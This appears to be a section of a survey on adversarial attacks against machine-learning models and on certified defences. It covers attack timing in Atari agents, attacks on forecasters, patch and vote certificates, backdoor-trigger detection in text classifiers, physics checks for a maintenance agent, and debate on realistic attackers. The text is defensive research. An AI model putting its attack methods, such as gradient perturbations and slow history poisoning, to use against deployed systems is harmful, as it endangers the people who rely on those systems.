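The value of an attack can also depend on what the model is about to do. In Pong, making an agent move the wrong way matters when the ball is about to reach the paddle, but hardly matters when the ball is on the other side of the screen. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) used the agent's preferences among actions to tell such moments apart.

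Under their rule, the attacker subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and attacks when the difference is above a threshold. If the agent has a 90% probability of moving up and a 5% probability of moving down, the difference is 85 percentage points, so the choice probably matters. If the probabilities are 35% and 30%, almost any action will do. To attack, the attacker computes a perturbation that makes the agent choose its least preferred action.

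Across five Atari games, Lin and colleagues used a threshold to decide when to attack, and did as much damage by attacking about 25% of the time as by attacking at every step. They found that figure by trying different thresholds and picking the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack. A real attacker would have to set the threshold beforehand, without knowing how many opportunities the game would bring.

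*INTARG* attacks a neural network that forecasts household electricity use one minute ahead. Alongside each forecast, a second model gives a range that should contain the true value. The attacker perturbs the input, using FGSM or one of two iterative versions of it, only when this range is among the widest 10% of recent ones. The attacker updates this width threshold as data arrives.

In practice, the attack targets the moments when electricity use is hardest to predict, many of which are peaks in demand. The paper describes these as the moments when the forecaster is most confident, but a wide range normally means that a forecast is uncertain, and the paper also says that the ranges widen in volatile periods.

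The INTARG attack produced up to 2.17 times the error of a comparison attack on one dataset and up to 2.42 times on the other. The comparison attack altered a similar share of the time steps but ignored uncertainty when choosing them. However, the researchers measured error only at the steps each method attacked, and INTARG picks steps where the forecast would probably have been poor anyway. They don't report the error at those steps without an attack.

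When the FGSM budget on the first dataset tripled from 0.05 to 0.15, the comparison attack's error doubled from 0.117 to 0.237, while INTARG's rose only from 0.253 to 0.297. This small rise suggests that most of INTARG's error did not come from the perturbations.

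## Can a defender rely on the attacker's limits?

Gradient attacks often get weaker when the attacker can't see the whole input, change all of it or finish computing in time. A defender who wants to rely on such a limit needs to know whether the evidence shows that a standard attack fails under it, that every attack fails under it, or that real attackers will face it at all.

Most experiments support only the claim about a standard attack, because a failed attack shows just that one method didn't find a damaging perturbation. For example, a defender who had tested DeepSpeech only with late PGD might have concluded that live speech was safe, although Chiquier and colleagues' predicted noise caused far more errors.

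*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 published defences that proved weaker than their designers had reported once other researchers attacked them more carefully.

A defender needs a proof, usually called a certificate, to show that every attack fails. The certificate covers every perturbation within a stated limit, so it holds whether or not the attacker uses gradients.

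### Counting the votes an attacker can change

The simplest certificates depend on the attacker controlling only part of the input. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes splitting the features into groups that don't overlap, training a separate model on each group, and combining their predictions by vote.

Suppose a detector uses 63 features in 21 groups of three, and its models vote 15 to 6 that a file is harmful. Each feature belongs to one group, so altering it can change at most one vote. An attacker who alters four features can bring the vote to 11 to 10, and the file is still blocked. With five features in five different groups, the attacker can turn the vote into 10 to 11 and get the file through. In general, the answer is safe against T altered features if

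votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2T.

The guarantee holds no matter how far the attacker moves each feature, whereas under the rule for random masks, an attacker can make up for a smaller mask with a larger budget. The guarantee also holds if the attacker knows every weight and sees the whole input. Because each feature reaches only one model, the guarantee covers changes to that feature in the training data too.

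Each model uses only a few features, which limits its accuracy. Larger groups would make the individual models more accurate but leave fewer votes. With seven groups of nine features, even a unanimous vote protects against only three altered features.

The limit T also applies to the number of features changed, not the number of edits. If adding one function to a program brings in ten side-effect features, that single edit could change ten votes. Grouping features that tend to change together would reduce this problem.

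### A certificate against patches

A patch changes many pixels, but all in one place. The PatchCleanser defence relies on this by covering parts of the image with blank squares and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to photos of German road signs.

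For an image of 32 by 32 pixels and a patch of 5 by 5, they used 36 overlapping positions for a blank square of 9 by 9. Wherever the patch is, at least one of these squares hides it completely. The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image 36 times, with the square in a different position each time. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority and add a second square in every possible position. If the answer never changes, return it.
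3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

An image is certified if, before any attack, the classifier labels it correctly with each of the 666 combinations of one or two squares.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and call the square that hides it A. With A in place, the image looks the same as it would without the patch, so the classifier labels it correctly whatever second square the defence adds. A wrong label obtained with another square fails the test in step 2, because adding A restores the correct label. If the majority label is wrong, the label obtained with A is in the minority and passes the test. The defence therefore always returns the correct label.

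With a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, only 4.8% of 2,000 test signs could be certified. A blank square in the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on signs with random pairs of squares over them, often near the centre. This raised the certified share to 60.0%, while accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

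They also attacked the new classifier with real adversarial patches, and the defended system still got 85.7% of the signs right. That result comes from a single attack aimed at the classifier without its defence. The 60.0% holds for every patch of that size in any position, so accuracy under the best possible attack is somewhere between the two figures.

The certificate applies to one square patch covering 2.4% of the image. It doesn't apply to two stickers, or to a patch as large as the one that stopped robots from completing their tasks, about 6.5% of the view. Defending against larger patches would require larger blank squares, and two of the current squares already hide up to 16% of the sign.

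### Finding the features that the attacker changed

Voting can also use random subsets of the features instead of fixed groups. Suppose a text has 100 words and each vote comes from a model that sees a random 20 of them. Any given word appears in 20% of the subsets, and at least one of any three given words appears in 49%. An attacker who alters three words can therefore change up to 49% of the votes, so the original label is certain to still win only if it led by more than 98 percentage points.

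When an attacker changes the label, the defender may still be able to find the altered words. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives each word a score proportional to how often the subsets containing it voted for the winning label. The attacker can change only the votes from subsets that contain an altered word. To overturn the result, the attacker must get many of those subsets to vote for the new label, which raises the scores of the altered words.

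Wang and Jia turn this into a guarantee. If an attacker changes the label by altering at most T features, at least a certain number of those features must be among the e highest-scoring ones. They compute that number for each input from the original votes and scores, then divide it by T to get the certified detection rate. In their tests on three sets of short texts and reviews, the rate rose when the method reported more words, used more subsets, or showed each model fewer words. It fell when the attacker could alter more words.

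The scores were also tested on actual attacks, including one in which the attacker had trained the model to respond to certain trigger words in film reviews. The five highest-scoring words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values, a standard measure of importance that was practical to run only on the underlying model and not on the whole vote.

This guarantee helps someone who already suspects that a label is wrong. The method lists the most important words for every text, attacked or not, so the list alone doesn't reveal an attack.

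### Limiting how long a change can matter

In a stream, a defender can limit how many answers each altered item affects by using a model that takes only the latest w items as input. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) studies such models. Each item can affect at most w answers before it leaves the window. A recurrent model has no such limit, because its hidden state can carry a perturbation forward indefinitely.

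Their defence adds random noise to each item before the model receives it. The noise blurs the difference between an altered item and the original, which limits how differently the model can behave. The proof has three steps:

1. Score each answer between 0 and 1. Altering one item by a distance r changes the expected score of any one answer by at most ψ(r), a number that measures how easy it is to tell the two noisy versions apart.
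2. The item affects at most w answers, so its total effect is at most w · ψ(r).
3. Averaged over the stream, the loss is greatest when the attacker alters every item by the same amount, because ψ flattens out as r grows.

If the average alteration is at most ε, this gives

loss in average performance ≤ w · ψ(ε).

For bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, and distances measured in the Euclidean norm, ψ(ε) is erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)), where erf is the error function from statistics. If ε is 0.1 and σ is 0.4, ψ(ε) is about 0.10:

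| Items in the window | Largest possible loss in average performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percentage points |
| 2 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 |
| 10 | nearly 100, so the guarantee is worthless |

A shorter window gives a better guarantee but leaves the model less context for each answer. Doubling the noise would halve the losses in the table, but noise also makes the model less accurate when nobody is attacking it. The noise has to be large compared with the attack. If an item consists of 4,000 audio samples, an ε of 0.1 corresponds to a typical change of 0.0016 per sample, about 250 times smaller than the noise.

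Kumar and colleagues tested the method on recognizing spoken digits and activities such as walking or sitting, the latter from motion sensors. Their attacker applied PGD to the newest item and used its budget only where it could cause an error. In both tasks, the protected models performed better under attack than the guaranteed minimum, and shorter windows gave stronger guarantees. The defence suits live use because it needs only one noisy copy of the input for each answer, while similar methods for images use around a million. The researchers haven't proved that the bound is tight, so the real losses may be much smaller.

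The bound covers more powerful attackers than those who target live speech. These stronger attackers may know the whole model, see each item before changing it, and change the same item differently each time it appears in a new window. Neither the proof nor the certificates for votes and patches rely on the attacker being unable to see future input. A defender can shorten a window or separate groups of features, but has no comparable way to stop an attacker from guessing what comes next.

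However, the guarantee applies only to the average. A loss of 5 percentage points over 1,000 answers is 50 extra errors, and the attacker can save them for the moments that matter most, such as when a car approaches a stop sign.

### Checking predictions against physics

The physical laws that govern a machine can also limit how far an attacker can move a prediction. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) studied an AI agent that orders maintenance based on a prediction of how many operating cycles a machine has left. An attacker who alters the sensor readings could cause a needless repair or hide a coming failure.

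A machine's remaining life doesn't go up by itself, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. ConfGuard takes the last 30 predictions it accepted for the machine, carries them forward at this rate, and uses their median as the expected value. If a new prediction is too far from the expected value, a person has to decide.

Suppose the expected value is 80 cycles, the tolerance is 20, and honest readings would give a prediction of 84. The check accepts anything from 60 to 100, so an attacker can lower the prediction by up to 24 cycles or raise it by up to 16 without setting off an alarm. Arunkumar and colleagues prove that, in general, the largest undetected shift is the tolerance plus the distance from the honest prediction to the expected value. That distance counts as negative when the attacker pushes the prediction away from the expected value, as an attacker raising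 it would here.

They compared this check with other defences on data from simulated jet engines. The table shows how often an attack made a healthy engine appear to need immediate maintenance. The fixed attack used one universal perturbation, while the adapted attack was designed to avoid triggering each defence.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Training on adversarial examples | 3.7% | 48.5% |
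| Rejecting uncertain predictions | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Rejecting unusual sensor readings | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics check | 0.6% | 4.6% |

Rejecting unusual readings works best against the fixed attack, but it only catches readings unlike the training data, and readings that resemble that data can still move the prediction a long way. The physics check limits the prediction itself. Its 4.6% is the exact worst case, whereas the other results for adapted attacks come from a search that may have missed better attacks.

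The bound assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the prediction model, the thresholds or the stored history, and that the history came from genuine readings. An attacker who stays in the system can violate the last condition by shifting the prediction a little at a time, because each false prediction that the check accepts becomes part of the history. In an idealized version of this attack, 63.8% of the predictions for healthy engines led to false alarms. Updating the reference only at inspections 25 cycles apart reduced this to 48.0%, but with inspections 50 cycles apart it was 65.5%, because the reference went out of date.

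The attacker can also set off the check on purpose. Arunkumar and colleagues found a perturbation that sent 96.1% of decisions to a person. None of those decisions would be wrong, but the agent would be nearly useless.

### Which attacker should a defence have to face?

A certificate for one small patch guarantees nothing if an attacker uses two. Researchers disagree about how closely the limits in a test should match those of real attackers.

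Researchers in this field usually test defenses against an attacker who knows everything about the model because, as Gilmer and colleagues put it, "a more powerful adversary can always mimic a weaker one." A defender who tests this way doesn't have to guess what attackers know or worry that the weights might leak.

The argument works only if the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Gilmer and colleagues showed how it fails otherwise, using a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. At the time, nobody had broken it within that limit. When the attacker could change the background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, typically within about six tries and without knowledge of the model. The person drawing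 lines knows less than a white-box attacker held to the 0.3 limit but has more freedom to change the image, so a classifier that resists one may not resist the other.

Real attackers often have this kind of freedom. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture to avoid automatic detection, and their viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker's change would have to be invisible, and found no compelling example. They also point out that an attacker can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations make this easier, because they increase the error rate on ordinary inputs.

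In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in a single month. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks that people had used for decades.

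Apruzzese and colleagues argue that an attacker will choose whichever working method takes the least time and money. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually count queries but not people's time. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

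The phishing evidence has a gap because the pages came from cases in which the detector was unsure. A successful gradient attack might make the detector confidently wrong, and such a page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their cost argument also depends on the price of an attack, which has probably changed since 2022.

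Attackers may not need gradients to exploit the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who searches much as a gradient attack does, but tries random changes and keeps the best. If such a search works, testing with gradients still reveals a weakness that matters, even if it overstates how quickly a real attacker would find it.

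The best argument for realistic tests is that defences take resources too. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is still valuable, because such attackers are more common. elShehaby and Matrawy make a similar point about network intrusion detection, where they consider most defences against gradient attacks to use a lot of resources for what they achieve.

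Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer, disagreed with part of it. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also argued that a defender should weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often attacks will happen. In the paper's example, a model trained to resist small perturbations is the better choice only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold applies only to attackers who make small perturbations, so a defender who also expects attackers to put bags over stop signs would have to calculate a separate threshold for those attacks.
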